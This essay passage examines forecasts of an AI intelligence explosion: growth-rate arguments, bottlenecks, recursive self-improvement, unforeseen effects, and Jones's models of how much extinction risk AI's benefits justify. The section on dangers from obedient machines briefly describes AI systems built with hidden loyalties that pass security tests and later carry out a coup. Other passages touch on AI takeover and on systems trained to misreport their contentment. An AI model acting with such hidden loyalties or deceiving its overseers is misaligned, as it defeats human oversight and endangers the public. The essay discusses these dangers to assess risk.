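Muehlhauser's argument for speed relies on Hanson's count of economic doublings, which came to nine, seven and ten in the three eras so far. In his 2008 article *Economics of the Singularity*, Hanson estimates that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years in the hunting era, every 900 in the farming era and every 15 in the industrial era. The pace therefore rose nearly 280-fold at the first transition and 60-fold at the second. After a third jump of similar size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

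This is a useful reply to anyone who thinks growth can't change much, because it has changed enormously twice, but it is poor evidence that growth is about to change again. There have been only three eras and two transitions, and Hanson gives no reason why an era should end after a certain number of doublings, calling the reason "as yet unknown". The counts also depend on rough guesses about prehistoric output and when each era began. The pattern has arguably failed already. The first two eras lasted nine and seven doublings, an average of eight, and at 15 years a doubling the industrial economy finished its eighth in about 1978. Someone using the rule then would have expected a new era to start at once. The delay could mean that a transition is overdue, as Muehlhauser thinks, but it could equally mean that there is no rule.

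### Experiments, factories and habits

Kevin Kelly is the best-known critic of the idea that progress is held back mainly by a lack of intelligence. In *Thinkism*, an essay on The Technium, he uses the title word for the belief that greater intelligence can solve problems by itself. He argues that no mind could discover how cells age just by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, because much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Someone has to run the experiments, and those on living things take days, months or years. Simulations would help, but researchers would have to check them against real cells, which would still age at their usual speed.

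Suppose a medical project takes ten years, with seven spent thinking and three spent waiting for experiments. An AI system that did all the thinking instantly would cut the project to three years, a little more than three times as fast. A system a thousand times more intelligent would finish no sooner unless it also shortened the wait. To finish in one year, it would have to cut the waiting by two thirds.

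Life extension would be especially slow to demonstrate. The oldest people alive are about 117, so even with a perfect drug today, nobody could turn 150 before the late 2050s. Amodei hopes that researchers will find reliable biological signs of ageing, which would let them test a treatment without waiting for the people taking it to grow old. Researchers would still have to confirm that these signs predict how long people live.

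Kelly's argument works best against the idea that everything changes overnight. He accepts that AI could speed up science and hopes that it will do so significantly, which is compatible with what Amodei expects. As a typical example of thinkism, he quotes a scenario in which a new superintelligence solves protein folding within hours and orders custom proteins by email. Since then, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that experimental methods would have needed about 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. However, AlphaFold could replace a vast number of experiments only because DeepMind trained it on structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. It also predicts a protein's final shape without explaining how the protein folds.

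Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, argues that if a million times as many minds began writing software tomorrow, hardware and energy would soon limit progress. He notes that many engines and power plants already reach 15 to 40% of the physical limit on their efficiency, which can therefore double once or twice more, but not three times. He also quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who points out that Intel has long used its own chips to design better ones. Despite this feedback loop, the company's growth slowed as it got larger.

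Vinding adds that computers have become vastly more powerful over the decades while economic growth has declined slightly. This is a fair warning, but computers did only part of the work then. If a person still has to do the rest, a faster computer speeds up the whole job only a little. MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast on AI and robots that can do nearly all of the work.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that even very capable AI would spread quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat AI as an important technology like electricity or the internet. They distinguish inventing better AI methods from developing products and getting them adopted, and expect the later stages to take decades because people and organisations have to change how they work. When factories first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine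 with one large motor and gained little. The big gains came some forty years after the first power stations, once owners had rearranged their factories around many small motors and retrained the workers. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect hospitals, banks and other places where mistakes have serious consequences to adopt AI slowly, however well it does in tests.

### The smallest estimate and the largest

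The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. He starts with research suggesting that AI can help with about 20% of the economy's tasks. A study of computer vision suggests that using AI would be profitable within ten years for about 23% of those tasks, or 4.6% of all tasks. In experiments, early AI tools cut labour costs by an average of 27%, which is about 14.4% of total costs. Multiplying 14.4% by 4.6% gives 0.66%. He thinks even this is probably too high, because the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn.

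On MacAskill and Moorhouse's scale, where technology normally improves by 1.25% a year, Acemoglu's figure is about six months of progress, while theirs is a hundred years. Most of this gap comes from what each calculation includes. Even if AI helped with every task in the economy and always paid for itself, Acemoglu's method would give only 14%, because it counts savings on things people already do. It leaves out new medicines, new materials and faster science, which he thinks unlikely to have a large effect within ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse count almost only these advances. They also start their decade when AI equals all human researchers, while Acemoglu starts his in 2024 with the tools of that time.

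The two estimates could therefore both be right. But Acemoglu's is a forecast for particular years, while the other depends on a kind of AI that may or may not arrive soon. Anyone who expects that kind of AI by the early 2030s has to think his figure will prove far too low.

### How the optimists answer

MacAskill and Moorhouse have several replies to the argument about bottlenecks. If experiments were scarce but thinking was abundant, AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing and designing the best ones. It could also find new results in old data. Scarce laboratory equipment would become very profitable, so people would build more of it and eventually have robots run it. An AI researcher could be an expert in dozens of fields, or work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes. In the ten-year project above, choosing experiments better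 might well cut the three years of waiting to one.

They also say that progress as a whole depends on the average across fields, so fast progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for slow progress in fields such as particle physics. This helps Muehlhauser's argument less, because someone with Alzheimer's disease gains little from a century of progress in mathematics unless it leads to a treatment. They mention in a footnote that the average can also mislead because an industry's share of the economy may shrink when it becomes much more productive. Farming once employed a large part of the American workforce and now produces less than 1% of the country's income.

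Their answer to physical shortages is what they call an industrial explosion. Factories have always needed people, so building more of them eventually led to a shortage of workers. If robots could do the work, factories could build more robots and more factories, and output might double every few years or even months. They don't expect energy or materials to run short early on, though the physical ceilings described earlier would stop the process in the end. They expect a gradual start because people would have to help build the first generations of robots. Today's robots are still clumsy outside controlled settings.

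Amodei replies to the argument about slow adoption by pointing to medicine. Clinical trials take years partly because most new drugs barely work, so it takes many patients to detect a benefit. When something works very well, approval can be quick. The COVID vaccines took nine months. He also says people generally use new medicines once they are available. He seems right about rich countries, but much less so about poor ones, where effective drugs can take many years to arrive.

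### Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

Most of these forecasts assume that AI will keep improving rapidly. AI that improves AI could sustain this pace after companies run out of money or electricity for larger computers. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a roughly even chance that this feedback loop would make progress accelerate. They compare it with the photocopier, which presumably saved time for the engineers designing the next photocopier, though that feedback loop died out almost at once.

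AI researchers were similarly divided in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. Grace's team asked what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimates were a 20% chance of dramatically faster technological progress within two years of that point and an 80% chance within thirty. These estimates had barely changed since 2016. They suggest that researchers expect progress to accelerate, but more slowly than the word "explosion" implies.

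The most detailed analysis so far, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026), examines when AI progress would accelerate by itself, with no extra researchers or computing power. In its basic model, better algorithms make further improvements easier or harder to find, and they also produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. Progress accelerates only if, through both effects combined, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1%. If the rate rises by less than 1%, growth slows because each round adds proportionally less than the one before.

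Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how close AI companies are to this threshold. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. By their calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since the first coding agents came out. At that rate, research productivity doubles about every eight points, rather than every five at 15%.

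So the loop existed in September 2026 but was probably too weak to sustain itself. Anthropic also reported that month that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI development. That doesn't rule out a smaller speed-up, such as 60%, and it is a company's assessment of its own field. Cunningham and colleagues call their estimate rough and say that the 9% has been rising, so AI could cross the threshold soon. Progress could also stall before then if researchers run short of data or computing power for experiments, or if AI proves poor at judging which ideas are worth trying.

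Crossing the threshold would not by itself make progress fast. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also accounts for the delay before an improvement leads to better research. Companies have to train, test and deploy a new model before it can help design the next one. If that takes a year, even a strong feedback loop can complete only one cycle a year.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising the code that trains AI models, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could become very good at the first without becoming much better at the second. Programmers can test a change to training code in hours and measure the result precisely. A surgeon treating a patient, or a government trying to house a growing city, gets much slower and less certain feedback, and so would an AI system doing the same work.

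## Why an unforeseeable future is not therefore a good one

Muehlhauser's unstated fourth premise is that the things nobody now foresees would be good. When Nathan Rothschild died of an infected abscess in 1836, his doctors could not have described penicillin or an atomic bomb. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists both among the things people invented between 1925 and 2025. The bomb is as good a reason to expect unimagined harms as penicillin is to expect unimagined benefits.

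### The symmetry argument

This objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A great change will have effects that nobody can now foresee.
2. The fact that nobody can foresee an effect is no evidence that it will be good, and no evidence that it will be bad.
3. Therefore the existence of unforeseen effects is not, by itself, a reason to expect the change to turn out better than its foreseeable effects suggest.

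Suppose the foreseeable effects of a new technology are worth 10, and it will also bring one large surprise worth either 50 or −50. If the two are equally likely, the expected value is still 10, although the actual result will be 60 or −40. If the surprise is 70% likely to be good, the expected value rises to 30. That increase depends entirely on the 70% estimate, and people's inability to picture the surprise is not evidence for it.

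Anyone who thinks good surprises are more likely than bad ones needs a reason other than that the future is unforeseeable. It doesn't follow that the two are equally likely.

People imagined most benefits and harms long before they knew how to bring them about. In Genesis, fire from the sky destroys Sodom and Gomorrah, but nobody at the time knew how to make a weapon that could do this. Sometimes one discovery brings both benefit and harm. Fritz Haber's process for making ammonia from nitrogen in the air is now used to make fertiliser for much of the world's food, and Germany used it to make explosives in the First World War.

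An unforeseeable future supports pessimism more than optimism in one respect, because some harms are permanent. If each major surprise has a 1% chance of ending civilisation, the chance of surviving a hundred of them is about 37%, however good the other surprises are.

### What could break the symmetry

The best reason to expect unforeseen discoveries to turn out well is that people choose how to use them. Röntgen found X-rays by accident, but doctors chose to use them to examine broken bones. Shoe shops used them to check whether shoes fitted, then stopped after a few decades because of the radiation. People generally keep what helps them and drop what doesn't, so even if discoveries are a matter of luck, their effects should tend to be good.

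The historical record suggests that unforeseen effects have been good more often than bad. In 1800 more than four in ten children died before age five, and now about four in a hundred do. If unforeseen effects had been bad as often as good, such a large and long rise in living standards would be surprising.

However, people mainly choose what is good for themselves. Farmers now keep tens of billions of animals a year in miserable conditions, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think this suffering may cancel out most or all of the gains in human well-being. If so, the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago. Many people would give animals less weight, but the example still shows what can happen to those who have no say in how others use a new technology.

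The record is also partly due to luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov had to talk his submarine's captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. If he had failed, any survivors might see twentieth-century technology as a terrible mistake. And if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to look back on it, so our survival so far is less reassuring than it seems.

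Choosing well takes time, too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the century from 1925 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the group had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a different and far riskier course. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe the problem as if technology advanced at its usual speed but everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

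All this assumes that people still make the choices. If AI systems made most of them and wanted what was good for people, the case for good surprises would be stronger, because the systems would be better than people at finding good uses for a discovery and spotting bad ones. If the systems wanted something else, they would keep the discoveries that served their own aims, and people could end up in the position of farm animals. Child deaths have fallen since 1800 in a world where parents, doctors and governments wanted children to live, so the fall is very weak evidence about a world run by agents who don't care whether children live.

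### Two readings of "successful"

Muehlhauser can reply that he was writing only about a *successful* intelligence explosion. Whether this helps depends on what the word means.

If "successful" means that the outcome is good, the fourth premise is true by definition, but it doesn't show how likely a good outcome is. Similarly, if a successful parachute jump is one in which the jumper lands safely, every successful jump ends well, but someone about to jump still needs to know how many jumps are successful.

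If "successful" means only that the AI systems obey someone, the outcome may still be bad, since it depends on who gives the orders and what they ask for. Suppose engineers have an 80% chance of making superintelligent systems obedient, and whoever controls them then has a 50% chance of using them well. The chance of a good outcome through obedient systems is 40%, but someone who uses "successful" to mean both that the systems obey and that the outcome is good might mistakenly put it at 80%.

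Muehlhauser's definition concerns good ends, so he doesn't make this mistake. But MacAskill and Moorhouse report that many people who expect superintelligence treat alignment as the only challenge that matters. On this view, either alignment fails and humanity permanently loses control, or it succeeds and people use AI to solve all their other problems. Their paper mainly argues against this view.

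### Dangers that remain if the machines obey

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenge" for any development whose handling changes the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth. They measure this on a scale from painless extinction now to a civilisation in which everyone is morally motivated and works together for the best outcome. The term covers more than existential risk. For example, a dictatorship that permanently seized 1% of all resources would count, even if the other 99% were used well.

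Their list includes AI takeover, but also several dangers that would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. One is that a few people could seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways this might happen. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. People running an AI project could build systems with hidden loyalties, such as military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a few senior officials could keep exclusive access to the AI systems best at planning, persuasion and hacking until they were strong enough to take over.

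In the past, anyone attempting a coup has needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Perfectly obedient machines would have attacked. Making machines more obedient, which reduces the danger from the machines themselves, can therefore increase the danger from the people who command them.

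Weapons are another danger. Rapid progress could bring new biological weapons, swarms of armed drones and, by the symmetry argument, weapons that nobody has thought of yet. It could also make existing weapons far more numerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that nuclear war would be even worse with a thousand times as many warheads. And not every owner of a powerful AI system would have decent aims. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, someone built a program called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity, though it was far too weak to do so.

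The treatment of digital minds is a harder problem, because nobody knows how they should be treated. If AI systems can have experiences that matter morally, people who own them as they now own software could wrong them on an enormous scale, even if the systems enjoyed their work. But if society gave them full political rights, they could soon outvote everyone else by copying themselves. Training AI systems to obey doesn't help with this problem and may conceal it, since a system trained to obey may also say it is content to do so even if it isn't.

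The list also includes the first to reach outer space claiming most of its resources, one generation fixing its values for all later ones, and AI making it harder for people to tell what is true. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that an obedient superintelligence could help a great deal by advising people on all of these. But some of the dangers may arrive before such an adviser does, and some solutions have to come early. For example, rivals are more likely to agree to share power while none of them knows who will end up with it. Once one of them has won, it has less reason to seek advice on sharing power.

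### Very good futures as a narrow target

Even if decent people ended up in control, the future might be much less good than it could have been. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue this in "No Easy Eutopia", the second of six essays in the *Better Futures* series from the research organisation Forethought. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in peace on an unspoiled Earth, or beyond it if they prefer, and may do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this future could fall far short of the best one possible, though most people would probably think it was about as good as the future could get.

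They measure how good a future is by comparing it with a gamble. Extinction scores 0, and a best feasible future, one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of what could happen, scores 1. A future scores 0.3 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5 and a eutopia if it scores above 0.9. They argue that only a narrow range of futures would be even mostly great. This is startling, since it means that many futures which seem wonderful would be worse than a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction. They add that someone could accept this and still think it wrong to take such a gamble for other people.

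Their main reason is that serious moral flaws are easy to miss. For most of the time since farming began, people lived in societies with slavery, brutal punishments or the subjugation of women, and even the victims often didn't see these as wrong. A common-sense utopia could have hidden flaws too. It might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. It might fill the world with machines that feel constant bliss but have no friends and learn nothing, which would be splendid if only pleasure matters but a terrible waste otherwise. People might never notice such flaws, especially if they had designed their children to be satisfied with the world as it was.

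Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so one flaw could greatly reduce it. If people get each of five factors half right, the value is 0.5⁵, or about 3% of the maximum. The table compares this with three other ways to combine five factors.

| How the factors combine | 50% on each | 90% on each | 100% on four, 10% on one |
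|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply them | 3% | 59% | 10% |
| Multiply them, but let total failure on one cost only half the value | 24% | 77% | 55% |
| Take the average | 50% | 90% | 82% |
| Take the average, with full marks for 50% or more | 100% | 100% | 84% |

So the 3% depends heavily on the decision to multiply. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend multiplying with the example of someone who has good health, money and close friends but suffers from severe depression, and whose life may be much closer to an average one than to the best. Multiplying is convincing for depression, which spoils nearly everything else, but less convincing for diversity. A world of happy, free people who were all very alike would be missing something, but few people would call it nearly worthless.

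In the version with footnotes, Forethought gives figures for multiplying five independent factors, each with a random value between 0 and 1. The average future then scores about 0.03, and three quarters of futures score below 0.034. About 1.5% reach 0.24, and only one in a thousand reaches 0.48. But the factors probably aren't independent, because a society with honest courts and free debate is likely to get several things right. If all five always had the same value, the average score would rise to about 0.17.

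Another objection is that value may level off. If a hundred billion happy people already bring value most of the way to its ceiling, a larger civilisation can't add much. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that this depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the universe as a whole, which may contain a vast number of other civilisations, then humanity's contribution is a tiny addition to an enormous total. The curve is nearly straight over such a small range, so doubling humanity's contribution would practically double the value it adds. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a utopia around one star would then achieve only a tiny fraction of the value humanity could add.

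The ceiling could instead apply only to humanity's own contribution. How easily we could reach a very good future then depends on how we weigh good against bad. If we total them separately, and both totals level off in the same way, a single star system full of misery could keep an otherwise blissful universe from being mostly great. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, very good futures become easy to reach. But then a million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of equal happiness would together be worth no more than extinction, and adding one common-sense utopia would make the whole future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible and conclude that eutopia is probably not easy to reach.

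Views without a ceiling on value have an equally strange result. If value keeps rising in proportion to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this can seem fanatical, and give it as one reason someone might want a ceiling. Every available view has absurd implications for a universe full of galaxies, so it isn't clear why absurdity should count most heavily against the one that agrees with common sense about a single planet. Moorhouse and MacAskill also set aside views on which some futures cannot be ranked against each other.

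People may still be likely to reach a narrow target. "No Easy Eutopia" compares eutopia to a small island, which a ship can reach if the crew know where it is and want to go there. A future with only 3% of the greatest possible value could also be marvellous. If the best future were a thousand times as good as the present, 3% of it would be thirty times as good. The paper therefore doesn't refute Muehlhauser's claim that the benefits could exceed what people can imagine, but it does suggest that people could get more than they imagined and still miss out on most of the possible value.

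### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that people should go ahead with AI because they cannot foresee where it will lead. He compares it to printing, whose effects nobody foresaw when it began. Printing made the scientific revolution possible and also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, yet he thinks anyone replaying history would choose to have it. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI. He considers every specific future unlikely, including extinction, and thinks people who argue themselves into fearing one of them overestimate how predictable the future is. He still supports work on alignment and has funded some of it.

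Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He asks readers to imagine that astronomers see a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. People would not relax just because they didn't know what it would do.

Alexander also considers two ways to improve Cowen's argument. One is that many inventions have not killed everyone, so inventions rarely do. But someone could equally count the times a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one and conclude that the earlier species always dies out. Which count to use depends on what we think AI most resembles. The other is that extinction is just one of a hundred possible futures and so has a 1% chance. Alexander answers that, by this reasoning, you could make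 the alien ship safer by thinking of more harmless reasons for its visit.

The symmetry argument applies to Cowen's position, because ignorance about AI's effects is no evidence that they will be safe. Cowen also contradicts his own claim that nobody can foresee these effects when he predicts, in the same post, that the good ones will considerably outweigh the bad.

Alexander's own advice is weaker. He says that if you are totally uncertain whether a statement is true, you should give it a 50% probability. That works for one statement alone, but if you know nothing about whether AI will kill everyone, leave people much as they are or make them flourish, you can't give all three a 50% chance. As with Cowen's long list of futures, the probabilities depend on how you divide up the possibilities. Alexander's estimate of a 33% chance of extinction is his judgement after a lot of thought, and Cowen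 can fairly ask for the reasons behind it.

Cowen is right that a long argument can seem more reliable than it is. If an argument has nine independent steps, each 80% likely to be correct, the chance that all nine are correct is only 13%. He also says that the more people discuss an open future, the gloomier they become, because destroying things is easier than creating them and disasters are easier to describe. This may well be a bias, but destroying things really is easier, so some of the gloom may be justified.

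The two sides have also asked each other for firmer commitments. Alexander wanted Cowen to say what probability he meant by "distant possibility". Two months after his post, Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, shared an interview in which he argued that the worriers needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give the state more power because of an uncertain danger. By September 2026 he was challenging them to make predictions that someone could invest in. The journalist Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answered that people worried about AI safety had mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chip company Nvidia, and that it had paid off well. Their advice is consistent with their worries, because nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die, and someone who expects AI to become very powerful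 before it becomes deadly has good reason to buy the shares.

Cowen's best argument, which Alexander doesn't quote, is that the calm, familiar world of recent decades is ending whatever anyone does about AI, so nobody can choose to keep it. Refusing to board a plane that might crash is sensible if you can stay safely at home, but less obviously so if your house is on fire. This answers people who treat a future without AI as safe, but it doesn't show that going ahead with AI is better, since one uncertain option can be much more dangerous than another.

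There are also more than two options. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, the former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner rejects both shutting everything down and simply going ahead. He wants an emergency programme of alignment research modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort that hurried COVID vaccines into production. Choosing among the three requires estimating how dangerous each would be, which Cowen's radical agnosticism rules out.

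## How much risk an enormous benefit can justify

Someone who expects enormous benefits from AI still has to decide how large a chance of extinction is worth taking to get them. Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, works through two small models of that decision in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He cautions in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, that his results are neither predictions nor recommendations. They are mainly useful for showing which assumptions the answer depends on.

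### How quickly extra consumption loses its value

The main benefit in Jones's models is higher consumption, or more of everything people buy and use. To weigh this against the loss of lives, he needs a utility function, which is a formula for how well off a given amount of consumption makes someone. He uses the standard one in economics, which has constant relative risk aversion, meaning that people judge gambles by percentages. If a woman living on £20,000 a year would refuse an even chance of gaining 20% or losing 15%, she would also refuse it if she lived on £200,000.

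utility = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's average, and ū is a constant that sets how much better it is to be alive than dead, with death counting as 0. γ (gamma) measures risk aversion. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra pound becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

With γ at 2, the formula simplifies to ū − 1/c. As consumption rises, 1/c shrinks towards zero, so utility approaches ū but never passes it. Utility has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1, and economists call this bounded utility. With γ at 1, known as log utility, utility has no ceiling because every doubling of consumption adds the same amount.

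Jones sets ū from how much money people want in return for accepting small risks of death. These amounts suggest that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. Today's utility is therefore 6 in the table, whatever the value of γ.

| Consumption | Utility if γ = 1 | Utility if γ = 2 | Utility if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's average | 6 | 6 | 6 |
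| Twice as much | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Ten times as much | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.495 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7 | 6.5 |

If γ is 2, the average American already has six sevenths of the utility that infinite consumption would bring. The physical limits on growth described earlier hardly matter in that case, because ten times today's consumption is nearly as good as an infinite amount.

### Running the AI for a few years

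In Jones's simple model, society can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes and then switch it off. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance of extinction. Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, to keep the mathematics easy.

Another year of using AI raises people's consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing them. The gain exceeds the loss as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 times a year's consumption. The multiple is 6 today and rises as people get richer, because money then matters less to them compared with staying alive. Society should therefore stop using AI when the multiple reaches 10.

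With log utility the multiple rises slowly, reaching 10 only when consumption is 55 times today's. That takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%. So people with log utility should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2 the multiple is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. Society should stop after four and a half years, having taken a 4% risk of extinction. With γ at 3 it should stop after two and a half years, having taken a 2% risk.

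If the danger is 2% a year instead of 1%, the multiple at which society should stop using the AI falls from 10 to 5. The multiple is already 6, so society should never switch the AI on, even with log utility. The same holds for any danger above 1.67% a year. Jones says he made up both the 1% and the 2%, and that the true figure could easily be either. A small error in estimating the danger could therefore change the right answer from forty years of use to none.

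Even if everyone knew the danger, people would still disagree about how much risk to accept. Someone who lives on half the American average and has a γ of 2 would want to run the AI for about eleven years and accept an 11% risk, because extra consumption is worth more to her. Jones points out in the SIEPR article that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Extinction would kill everyone regardless of their risk tolerance, so someone has to decide whose γ counts, and the model provides no way to make that decision.

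### The cutoff for infinite consumption

Jones's second model asks for a risk cutoff, which is the highest one-time probability of extinction at which going ahead is still worthwhile. If humanity survives, AI immediately makes consumption infinite. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year for ever. When AI has no effect on how long people live, the formula is:

cutoff = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)g/r)

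The value of a year of life, v, is 6, and normal growth, g, is 2%. The last term, r, is how much less each year counts than the one before. Jones also sets it at 2%, half because people care somewhat less about later years and half because 1% of people die each year.

- With γ at 2, the cutoff is 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1%.
- With γ at 3, it is 1/13 × 1/3, or 2.6%.

For a γ of 2, the 1/7 is the gap between today's utility and the ceiling, as a share of the ceiling. The 1/2 is there because ordinary growth would gradually close that gap anyway, so AI contributes only half of it. The totals give the same result. A utility of 7 every year is worth 7 ÷ 0.02 = 350 in all, and the future without AI is worth 325. Giving up a certain 325 for a chance of 350 makes sense only if the chance is at least 92.9%.

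Infinite consumption therefore justifies surprisingly little risk. If AI instead raised growth to 10% a year, the cutoffs would be 4.9% and 1.9%, so moving from 10% growth to infinite consumption adds at most about two percentage points. With log utility, however, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing, which is one reason he prefers a γ above 1.

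Longer lives change the result much more. Jones supposes that AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Extra consumption is worth less and less to someone who already has plenty, but an extra year of good life is worth about as much as the year before it. Halving the death rate lowers r from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the same yearly utility worth a third more in total. That increase alone would justify a risk of up to 25%.

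The 30% cutoff doesn't depend on counting future generations. It comes out the same for a population in which nobody is born and everyone discounts their own future by 1% a year. But counting them can move the cutoff a long way in either direction. When Jones gives later years much more weight and keeps the death rate the same, the cutoff for infinite consumption with γ at 2 falls to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If the death rate halves, the cutoff rises above 90%, because the planner adds up everyone's well-being and the population grows permanently faster when births continue at the same rate.

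Jones also assumes that humanity is safe if it doesn't use AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to models of this kind because risky technologies already exist and further progress may help people control them. If there is a 5% chance that something else will soon destroy humanity unless a safe AI prevents it, the 7.1% cutoff rises to 11.8%. But Jones's planner must go ahead now or never, whereas real people could first spend time making AI safer. Jones mentions this option himself, and Bostrom considers the choice of date in a 2026 paper. Jones also says that many people think a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, while his models treat the two as equally bad.

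### If new goods raise the ceiling

The low cutoffs depend on a ceiling that Jones estimated from how people behave with the goods they have now. If AI brought new kinds of benefits, such as the modes of being Bostrom describes, the ceiling might rise.

In his talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Phil Trammell imagines a society called the Golden Horde, whose only consumer good is the horse. Its economists would find that more horses make people better off, but only up to a limit, and they might conclude that further growth could do little to improve people's lives. Yet Trammell thinks a middle-class American today is better off than a middle-class member of the Horde could be with any number of horses. He specifies the middle class to exclude the pleasure Genghis Khan would get from having more horses than everyone else.

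In Trammell's model, the utility from each good has a ceiling, and total utility is the sum across goods, so doubling the range of goods doubles the overall ceiling. A loaf twice the usual size doesn't count as a new good, because people could already buy two loaves. According to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell thinks models without new products can understate the benefits of growth by any amount.

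Adding goods up like this probably overstates the benefit. A day has only 24 hours, so someone who takes up video games has less time to ride. A new good raises the ceiling only by as much as it improves on whatever it replaces. Medicines that give people more years or more energy avoid this problem better than most goods do.

In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) estimate how much the ceiling has risen. They use the extra pay that people want for dangerous jobs to infer how much money people would give up to stay alive. That amount depends on how good people expect the rest of their lives to be and on how much an extra dollar is worth to them. Between 1940 and 2024, it rose by 6% a year in the United States, while the value of an extra dollar fell by an estimated 3.7% a year. The difference of 2.3% a year implies that the rest of an American's life is about seven times as good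 as in 1940. Another version of the calculation gives a fivefold rise, while the usual method, which assumes a fixed ceiling, gives a doubling.

But the sevenfold figure is hard to trust. All of the rise came before 1980, and the same calculation implies that American lives then got about a fifth worse by 2024. The result also depends heavily on the interest rate used. Trammell and Jones report that if the right rate is four percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how far new goods have raised the ceiling, though the horses are better evidence that new goods can raise it.

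The following calculation is not Jones's, but it uses his formula and keeps his other assumptions for infinite consumption with an unchanged death rate. With γ at 2, doubling the ceiling from 7 to 14 raises the value of the future with AI from 350 to 700. The future without AI is still worth 325, so going ahead makes sense if the chance of survival is at least 325/700, or 46%.

| Ceiling with AI | Cutoff if γ = 2 | Cutoff if γ = 3 |
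|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% higher | 16% | 11% |
| Twice as high | 54% | 51% |
| Ten times as high | 91% | 90% |
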